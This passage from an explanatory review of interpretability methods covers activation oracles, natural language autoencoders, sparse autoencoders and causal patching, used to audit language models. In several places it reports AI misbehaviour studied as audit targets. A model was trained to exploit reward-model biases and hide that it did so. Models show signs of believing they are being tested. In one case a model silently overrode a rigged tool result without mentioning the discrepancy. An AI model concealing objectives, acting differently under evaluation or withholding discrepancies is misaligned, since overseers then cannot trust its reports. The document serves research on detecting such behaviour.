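where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Dividing hₖ by its own length leaves only its direction, so the oracle gets no information about how strong the target's activation was. It then processes the rest of its prompt and writes an answer one token at a time, without ever receiving the target's text.

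Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on three kinds of task: answering questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text (for example, whether a film review is positive), and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after those whose activations were recorded. The training activations never came from fine-tuned models, so an oracle that identifies a word planted in a model by fine-tuning has generalized well beyond its training. None of these tasks trained the oracles to indicate how likely their answers were to be correct.

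### Calibration error and the Brier score

To measure calibration, testers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are correct. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

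The *Brier score* looks at each answer separately. If answer *i* has confidence cᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over N answers

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose an oracle gives five answers at 90% confidence, four of them correct, and five at 30%, one of them correct. Confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points in each bin, so the ECE is 0.10. The squared errors are 0.01 for each correct answer at 90%, 0.81 for the wrong one, 0.49 for the correct answer at 30% and 0.09 for each wrong one. They add up to 1.70, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.17.

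Now suppose the oracle gives the same ten answers but states 50% confidence every time. Half are correct, so the ECE is a perfect 0, but the confidence no longer helps identify the correct answers. The Brier score rises to 0.25. AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one (counting ties as half), falls from 0.80 to 0.50. A low ECE therefore means little unless testers also report how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

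### Five ways to get a confidence from an oracle

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five methods on four oracles, built on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. They tested each method on 6,000 samples per oracle, combining 20 target models with one secret word each, 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle. Without activations, an oracle would get the same input for all 20 words and could be right at most 5% of the time. With activations, accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%, depending on the oracle and the method.

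The simplest confidence measure is the *probability of the answer*, the product of the probabilities the oracle assigned to the tokens of its answer word. It tends to be too low because it counts only one of the many ways to write the same answer.

For *agreement*, the researchers ask the same question 20 times with some randomness in the sampling. They take the most common answer word as the answer and its share of the 20 answers as the confidence.

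A *written number* is the oracle's reply to the follow-up question "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" *Label scoring* uses the same question but allows only five replies, from "very low" to "very high". The researchers calculate the probability that each label would be the oracle's next words, and one version uses the probability of "very high" as the confidence.

*Forced choice* requires a list of possible answers. The researchers calculate the probability that the oracle replies with each of the 20 secret words, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 100%. The most probable word is taken as the answer, and its rescaled probability as the confidence.

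The table gives the range of results over the four oracles, with agreement measured at the standard sampling setting.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 22–43% | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Label scoring ("very high") | 22–43% | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
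| Written number | 22–43% | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |

Forced choice was the most accurate method on every oracle. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. Instead, the oracles output "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. In those cases, forced choice gave the right word 32% to 48% of the time. General words like "secret" take up probability that would otherwise go to the secret word, an effect called *surface form competition*. Restricting answers to a fixed list removes these general words. Confidence also helped identify correct answers, since at least nine in ten of the more confident half were correct on every oracle.

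Agreement works without a list. It does better than the probability of a single string because it counts different ways of writing the same word as one answer, and its worst ECE was lower than the worst ECE of any other free-text method. But agreement measures consistency, so an oracle that repeats the same mistake 20 times gets a confidence of 100%. How often this happens depends on the *temperature*, which controls randomness. At 0.3, the Gemma-2-9B oracle mostly repeated itself but was right only 22% of the time, and its ECE was 0.613. At 1.5, its ECE was 0.054. Torrielli and colleagues suggest choosing the temperature at which average agreement on a few words with known answers matches the accuracy on those words. Five such words were enough to come close to the best setting.

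The confidence numbers the oracles wrote carried no useful information. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right 21.7% of the time, which gives an ECE of 0.783 (1 − 0.217). Qwen3.6-27B's oracle gave higher numbers, on average, to its wrong answers than to its correct ones. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to chat models' tendency to report high confidence whether or not they are right. The oracles do compute something related to their errors, because label scoring separated correct from wrong answers fairly well. "Very high" was nearly always the most probable label, but its probability varied with correctness.

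Recalibration on labeled data can hide the written number's failure. The researchers used half of the Qwen3-8B samples to fit a formula that corrects the stated confidence, and the ECE on the other half fell from 0.579 to 0.009. Since nearly all the written numbers were the same, the formula could do little more than replace them with the average accuracy, like the oracle that always states 50%. When the researchers fitted the formula on ten of the words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE was 0.219 because the average accuracy differed between the two sets.

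### What 20 words say about an open-ended audit

The 6,000 samples cover only 20 words, and some words were much easier than others. With the agreement method, Qwen3-8B's oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%. Its average accuracy of 40.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points if all the samples were independent, but about 10 points if the 20 words are treated as the independent cases. The main comparisons between methods are more reliable. When Torrielli and colleagues randomly resampled the words, forced choice still had the best AUROC and the written number the worst in at least 98% of the draws.

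A search for unknown problems also differs from the word game, where every target had a secret and the list of candidates always included it. Forced choice divides 100% among the candidates, so it would name one even if the right answer were missing from the list or the target had no secret. The study included neither case, so its results don't show how confident the oracles would be in them.

The list helped even with free text, because the researchers searched each output for the 20 words and took the first one they found as the answer. To measure agreement between sentences, an auditor would first have to decide whether "it wants to keep users talking" and "it maximizes engagement" are the same answer. The researchers also used known answers to choose the layer, a comparison that someone looking for an unknown problem can't run. With activations from the middle of Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle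 was right 6% of the time, about as often as a guess, compared with 41% at three quarters of the model's depth.

Forced choice is easier for an auditor with a specific suspicion, because the suspicion supplies the candidate answers. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask an oracle whether the target believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment" and compare the probabilities of the two words. They ask the question in both orders and average the results, since a model may favor the option it read last. This makes forced choice practical outside the word game, but the comparison will favor one word even if the activations contain no belief about evaluation or deployment.

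Torrielli and colleagues recommend that auditors with neither candidates nor labeled examples use confidence to decide which answers to check by hand first. For this purpose, the order of the answers matters more than calibration. On the oracle where agreement performed worst, it would rank a wrong answer above a correct one in more than a quarter of comparisons between the two.

Checking by hand also requires an answer that is specific enough to be wrong. Torrielli and colleagues report that Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check. Confidence in such an answer can be high and perfectly calibrated even though an auditor learns nothing from it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the example "the model is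 processing text", which is true of every activation. One measure of informativeness proposed in the paper is −log μ, where μ is the share of activations for which a statement is true. For this statement μ is 1, so its informativeness is 0. An evaluation that counted only accuracy would reward an oracle for such answers.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

The wording of a question put to an oracle can suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores of oracles trained for the study by about 10%. One of these oracles, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented a rationale about memorable brand names. The natural language autoencoder, the study's main subject, describes an activation without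 being given a question.

The autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the target. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation h inserted in place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* reads only this text and produces a vector ĥ, its estimate of the original activation. The researchers scale every activation to a length of 1 and train the two models to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*:

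1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations).

This is 0 if the reconstructor always predicts the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly.

A fresh copy of the target model writes nonsense when an activation appears in its prompt, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Together, the two already explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Next, the verbalizer wrote its own descriptions and earned a higher reward for those that led to a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor kept learning from the same descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial model helped keep the text readable. By the end, the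 autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from false text

The reward depends on the recovered vector, not on whether the verbalizer's description is true. In one case, the verbalizer claimed that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage never names. The claim is false, but the chronicle is closely related to the subject, so naming it can still help the reconstructor recover a vector for Korean history.

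When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Among false claims, removing those related to the passage did more damage than removing unrelated ones. Both differences held on average but were too noisy for checking a single claim in one description.

A true and informative description can also receive no reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple case. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right, 4 when it points left, and 2 when it points up or down, for an average of 2. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out up and down, but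 the error is then 0 or 4 with equal probability, so the average is still 2. In general, the smallest achievable error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description, so information that leaves μ unchanged earns no reward.

Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor in one publicly released autoencoder produces closer reconstructions from true descriptions than from false ones. The test compared the correct description of each of 40 activations with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The correct description produced the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then changed a single claim in a description so that it mentioned something absent from the conversation. The original produced the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time (sample size of 35, standard error of 6.7 points). A 95% interval runs from about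 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

This test favored the autoencoder in one respect, because it compared the reconstructor's guesses with the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But Denamganaï assumed that each original description was true. If a description already contained several false claims, the test compared one partly false text with another, which makes a result near 50% less surprising.

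### How much of the text is invented

Invented details of this kind are called *confabulations*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check them against the passage given to the target, and found a substantial rate of false claims. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims had at least some connection to the passage. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true, but the repetitions are not independent confirmation because neighboring activations come from nearly the same text.

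Lek and colleagues tested the accuracy of descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. One language-model judge labeled each claim in a description as supported by the source text, contradicted by it or unsupported. Another judge saw only the description and answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or grammatical tense.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up | Questions answered correctly from the description |
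|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

A description can therefore convey what a passage is about even when most of its details are unsupported. Lek and colleagues trained an autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B. When a source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the autoencoder produced "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The names were wrong, but a reader would learn correctly that the text was giving someone's real name.

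These percentages come from a judge that compared claims with the source text, not with the target's internal state, so they aren't quite the error rates an auditor wants. A correct statement that the target expects a certain word next could count as unsupported because the word isn't in the text yet. Nobody has a comparable figure for claims about a model's plans or beliefs, which are the claims that matter most in an audit and the hardest to check.

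The two studies found different effects of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages both increased as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues propose *Flow-NLA*, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy version of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. In the example above, a noisy vector might lie halfway between "up" and "right", and the description "horizontal" would show that the original was "right". Training can then reward true information that it did not reward before. On three models, this method kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in confabulation. It still rewards descriptions for predicting the activation, not for being true,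 so it could also reward false claims.

### Checking a description by other means

Because single claims in the descriptions are unreliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they then test with other methods. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still switched languages when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples in the data.

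In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly sparse-autoencoder features affect a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem and outweighed the feature for the tool's result.

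Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test causal claims. At the end of a line of verse about grabbing a carrot, the descriptions indicated that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions, along with related words, and converted both versions into vectors. They then steered the model with the difference between the vectors. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, but the steering worked as intended only about half the time, and some of the new lines were incoherent.

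Whether a model believes it is being tested is harder to verify, because nobody can observe the belief. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to a test. Flags were more common on tests than on ordinary use. The flag rate also rose when the researchers steered the model toward awareness of testing, and tended to fall when they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. This is evidence that the flag rate follows the belief, but the researchers say it isn't calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

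The measure also misses cases and raises false alarms. In a blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly said it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. It flagged two of 50 transcripts of real programming work, both about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor and found that the rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests. With only 50 transcripts, however, the true false-alarm rate on such work could be between about 0.5% and 14%.

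### Auditing with an autoencoder

These case studies are selected examples and give no success rate. To get one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an automated audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant based on the model with the hidden objective from the 2025 auditing game. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in *reward models*, the systems that score replies during training. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded only if its report showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just that it added chocolate to recipes.

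Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that agents with an autoencoder but no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without an autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

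Autoencoders also improved results for agents that could search all the training data. They did not help when agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, where a simple query for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately. They also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

Without access to the training data, even agents with an autoencoder missed the hidden motivation in at least 85% of runs. All the runs concerned one model, so the rate may be very different for another. The rate also depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model produced descriptions that mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had no obvious reason to prefer the earlier layer. The rate also depends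 on the grading. The researchers found that an existing rubric undervalued reports that used evidence from a model's internals, so they extended it to give credit for that evidence. They tuned the extended rubric on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then applied it unchanged to every agent.

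## Whether sparse autoencoders recover the features that are there

In the Claude Haiku 3.5 audit, the sparse autoencoders had no feature for the idea that the natural language autoencoder's descriptions revealed. An auditor using only the sparse autoencoders could not have told whether the model lacked the idea or the sparse autoencoders had missed it.

Sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and that an activation x is a sum of the few directions that apply to the current text:

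x = Σ aⱼfⱼ.

Here fⱼ is the direction of a *true feature*, one that the model itself uses, and aⱼ is its strength, which is usually zero. A model can have many more features than its activations have dimensions if few features are active at once, which researchers call *superposition*. A dictionary's detection rate is the share of true features that match one of its *learned features*. Nobody has the full list of a language model's true features, so nobody can calculate this rate directly. Researchers instead build artificial activations from features they chose, or compare a trained autoencoder with one whose parts are random.

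### Artificial activations with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of these features. The researchers trained autoencoders with 3,200 learned features and a target of 20 active at a time, so the settings matched the data.

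The four designs tested differ mainly in how they keep most features at zero. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. JumpReLU learns the threshold above which a feature becomes active. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so that the first few features have to reconstruct the activation on their own.

For each true feature, the researchers found the learned feature with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When all true features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a match above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

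In a second version, some features were much more common than others, as researchers observe in real autoencoders. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The training objective barely rewards a sparse autoencoder for finding rare features. Korznikov and colleagues spread the features' frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 316,000 activations to 1 in 16. The rarer half of the features account for about 0.7% of all feature activity, so a dictionary could miss all of them and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance. Rare features are therefore a blind spot, and a feature for concealing a failed payment could easily be among them.

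These activations are simpler than real ones because the features are independent of one another. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder. They also doubt that TopK's advantage carries over to language models, where TopK did no better against random baselines than the other designs.

### SynthSAEBench: matched directions and matched firing

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active too. Features with the same parent are never active together, and some features tend to occur together. The standard test uses dictionaries of 4,096 features because real dictionaries are probably also smaller than the number of features in the model.

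One of the benchmark's two main measures of quality, the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones. An algorithm pairs learned and true features one to one to maximize their total similarity, and the MCC is the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs.

The *F1 score* tests whether a learned feature is active at the right times. If the learned feature serves as a detector for its matching true feature, *recall* is its detection rate and *precision* is its positive predictive value. F1 combines them:

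F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Neither measure is a detection rate for the whole model, because both average only over what the dictionary contains. A dictionary of 4,096 true features, each active at exactly the right times, would score perfectly on both while leaving out three quarters of the list.

No autoencoder design came close to recovering the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best MCC and an F1 of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Supervised probes, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations did contain the information. Allowing more features to be active at once raised recall but lowered precision.

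Matching Pursuit autoencoders had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. They choose features one at a time, picking whichever best fits what remains of the activation. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, these autoencoders explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, because they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

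Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the weakness lies in the autoencoders, since every concept in the benchmark really is a direction. The small dictionaries contribute to the weakness, because an autoencoder with too few features can reconstruct more by mixing several true features into one. They consider this part of the problem to solve, since users of real dictionaries face it too. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly those features correlate, so the benchmark's scores are not estimates for any real model.

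Rankings of autoencoder designs may not hold across studies either. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, TopK ranked first and Matryoshka last on a similar measure of matched directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include TopK, and the two groups used different training settings.

### Random baselines on real models

Without a list of true features, researchers can still test whether an autoencoder scores better than one that had little chance to learn them. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions and adds them up. Korznikov and colleagues trained versions in which one of these parts kept its random starting values. In a less restricted version, the decoder's directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting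 direction.

The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature for a concept, where guessing gives 0.5. For causal editing, researchers change features to alter one fact in the model's output but not another, such as moving Paris to Japan while Parisians still speak French.

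| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The random versions also had features that were easy to label. In the usual test, one language model describes a feature from the passages that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate it. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and the one with a nearly fixed decoder scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a given concept by chance.

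Their summary that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong, because it takes the best baseline for each score and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across three model layers and two designs, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also found a clear benefit from training in a vision model. At one layer, trained autoencoders used 552 active features per token, while those with random decoders used 1,177 and still reconstructed the activations less well.

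The nearly fixed decoder also has some room to learn, because a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to about 37 degrees from where it started. A direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with that feature, so some of the decoder's success may come from learning. But when the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, which reduces the reachable similarity to about 0.3, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

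Some scores barely fall even when an autoencoder fails completely. On Llama-3-8B, one autoencoder with a fixed decoder explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing. Its causal editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. Without this baseline, a reader could have taken 0.527 for moderate success.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend training the baselines with the same data and settings as any new design and reporting the gap on each score separately. They trained each autoencoder in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so this comparison is practical for models of this size.

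### Which benchmark scores track true quality

Most of these scores come from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated six of the tests on the same autoencoder to measure random variation, tracked the scores during training, and adapted some of the tests to SynthSAEBench, where he could compare the scores with the autoencoders' true quality.

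For the last part, he trained 35 autoencoders and calculated rank correlations between the benchmark scores and the MCC. A correlation of 1 means the score ranks the autoencoders in the same order as the MCC, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Score | What it tests | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features suffice to recognize a concept | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting features removes a misleading cue | 0.65 with 10 deletions, −0.64 with 500 |
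| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one class's features leaves other classes intact | −0.03 with 10 deletions, 0.60 with 500 |
| Automatic interpretation | Whether a description predicts when a feature is active | Not testable on artificial data |
| RAVEL (causal editing) | Whether editing features changes only the intended fact | Not testable on artificial data |

Chanin advises against using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation at all. With 500 deletions, both scores fell as training continued, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Even with the usual 10 deletions, a dictionary of true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal.

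Sparse probing passed, but a near-perfect probing score is weak evidence of how well a dictionary matches the model. When the classifier could use 16 features, nearly every trained autoencoder recognized single true features more than 99% of the time, even though the autoencoders' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The sixth score, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable. Chanin calculated how far apart two single scores must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With one feature per concept, they must differ by at least 0.035 on the five-dataset version and 0.004 on the larger one. In the table, the fully trained autoencoder and the one with a fixed decoder differ by 0.029, which a single run of the smaller version could easily miss. Some of the apparent ties with random baselines may therefore be due to noise. The larger version would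 be a better check, although it also did not reliably separate variants of the same design.

Automatic interpretation needs real text and causal editing needs a real language model, so both remain unvalidated. Repeated tests gave similar results for automatic interpretation and for the combined causal editing score, but this consistency does not show that either one measures the right thing.

### Whether another run finds the same features

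If a sparse autoencoder recovers a model's features, a second training run should find most of them again. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how the amount of training data affects agreement between autoencoders' features. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired each autoencoder's features with the reference's twice, once by encoder similarity and once by decoder similarity. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings chose the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7.

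| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These results are for Gemma-2-2B. ReLU, the original design, uses a penalty to keep most features inactive. With 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference's, so similar performance didn't mean similar features. The looser criterion, that both pairings gave the same partner, held for 67% of BatchTopK features at 5 million tokens. But such partners can have different meanings, as when a feature for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

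The study doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from having less data, since that would require a second run on 500 million tokens. In two of the three example pairs, the two features have the same index number in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random values. If they did, independent runs might agree even less.

Features that differ between runs may still carry information about the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Ghosh et al., 2026) found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in groups of directions that do recur. For example, two runs may recover the same plane but with different pairs of axes. An auditor can learn something from the plane, but has no reason to treat either run's axes as the model's own concepts. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that features are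 real either, since two decoders fixed at the same random values would agree perfectly.

### Errors in automatic labels

Even a correctly recovered feature is of little use to an auditor if its label is wrong. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for finding such errors and had three experts use it on the 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, the tool displayed a description from each of three language models beside passages that activated the feature.

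The experts judged between 45% and 51% of the features to be well explained. They attributed most of the failures to the autoencoder, because those features were active on passages with nothing obvious in common. In other cases, the passages shared a pattern, such as a word ending or topic, that the descriptions left out. If the experts are right, better labeling would fix only a minority of the failures.

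These percentages are rough. Each expert gave a final category to about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with labels that one member of their team had assigned to 233 features with help from a language model. Averaged over the categories, the F1 score was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own judgments and only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The 233 features included many difficult cases, so the classifier may do better on ordinary ones.

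When the researchers used automatic scores without human judgment, they identified only 10% of the features that had no coherent pattern and passed 58% of those features as well explained. Experts identified 67% to 87% of the incoherent features in their sessions. Automatic scoring can therefore give an incoherent feature a label that looks trustworthy.

Researchers cannot see some errors when they examine one feature at a time. One feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each description looked accurate by itself, but someone who used the first feature to detect words beginning with "sta" would miss one of the most common. If a feature for deception had a similar gap, researchers who relied on it would miss some cases of deception, even though the dictionary contained a feature with the right name.

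### What a missing feature means, and when a dictionary is still useful

Suppose an auditor searches the refund agent's dictionary for a feature about concealing failed payments and finds none. The concept may have been too rare in the autoencoder's training data, the autoencoder may have spread it over several features, or its feature may have the wrong label. Failing to find the feature is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the concept, unless someone has measured how often the dictionary recovers concepts of that kind.

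An auditor who has labeled examples of a concept can check directly whether any feature corresponds to it, though this test covers only the labeled concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports this check for simple concepts, such as the word "actor" as the subject of a sentence. Ordinary autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, but their features matched the concepts less closely than the features of autoencoders trained with the labels.

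Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that a dictionary doesn't have to be complete to be useful. An auditor looking for leads needs only one informative feature, like those that pointed the AuditBench agent toward AI policy, and can test the resulting suspicion by other means. Similarly, Ghosh and colleagues consider small amounts of training data sufficient for many purposes, but want researchers to check reproducibility whenever a conclusion depends on individual features.

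This reply is reasonable for positive findings, but it needs evidence from the task itself, because good reconstruction isn't enough. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes a stricter test of reconstruction, in which researchers run the model with the reconstructed activation in place of the original. Yet when Korznikov and colleagues made a similar substitution, autoencoders with nearly fixed decoders did about as well as fully trained ReLU ones.

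A more convincing test would give auditors the same task with a trained dictionary, a random dictionary and no dictionary. If the random dictionary helps as much as the trained one, the benefit may come from seeing varied examples of the model's text rather than from the learned features. AuditBench compared agents with and without an autoencoder but did not include a random dictionary.

The comparison should also include a simpler method where one exists. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which ordinary probes outperformed probes built on autoencoder features, even when labeled data were scarce or noisy. A shop that already has examples of false refund messages would probably do better to train a probe on them. The case for an autoencoder is strongest when nobody knows what to look for. Its usefulness then depends on how often it helps auditors find problems they would otherwise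 miss.

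## Controls and error bars for circuits and causal claims

Random baselines showed that an autoencoder can score well on some metrics even when it has learned little. Causal claims rest on stronger evidence, because researchers change the model and measure the effect. These claims still need controls, because the result depends on which prompts the researchers choose, what they change and how they measure the effect.

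### From an intervention to a fidelity score

In a standard test case, GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should predict "Mary". Researchers take the raw score it gives to "Mary", subtract the score for "John", and ask which heads produce the difference.

In *activation patching*, they run the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupted one, for example with other names, so that "Mary" loses its advantage. They then repeat the corrupted run while copying in the activations of the chosen heads from the clean run. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, expresses the result as

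recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) ÷ (clean score − corrupted score),

counting values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. If the difference between the names is 4 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted one and 3 after patching, the recovery is 0.75.

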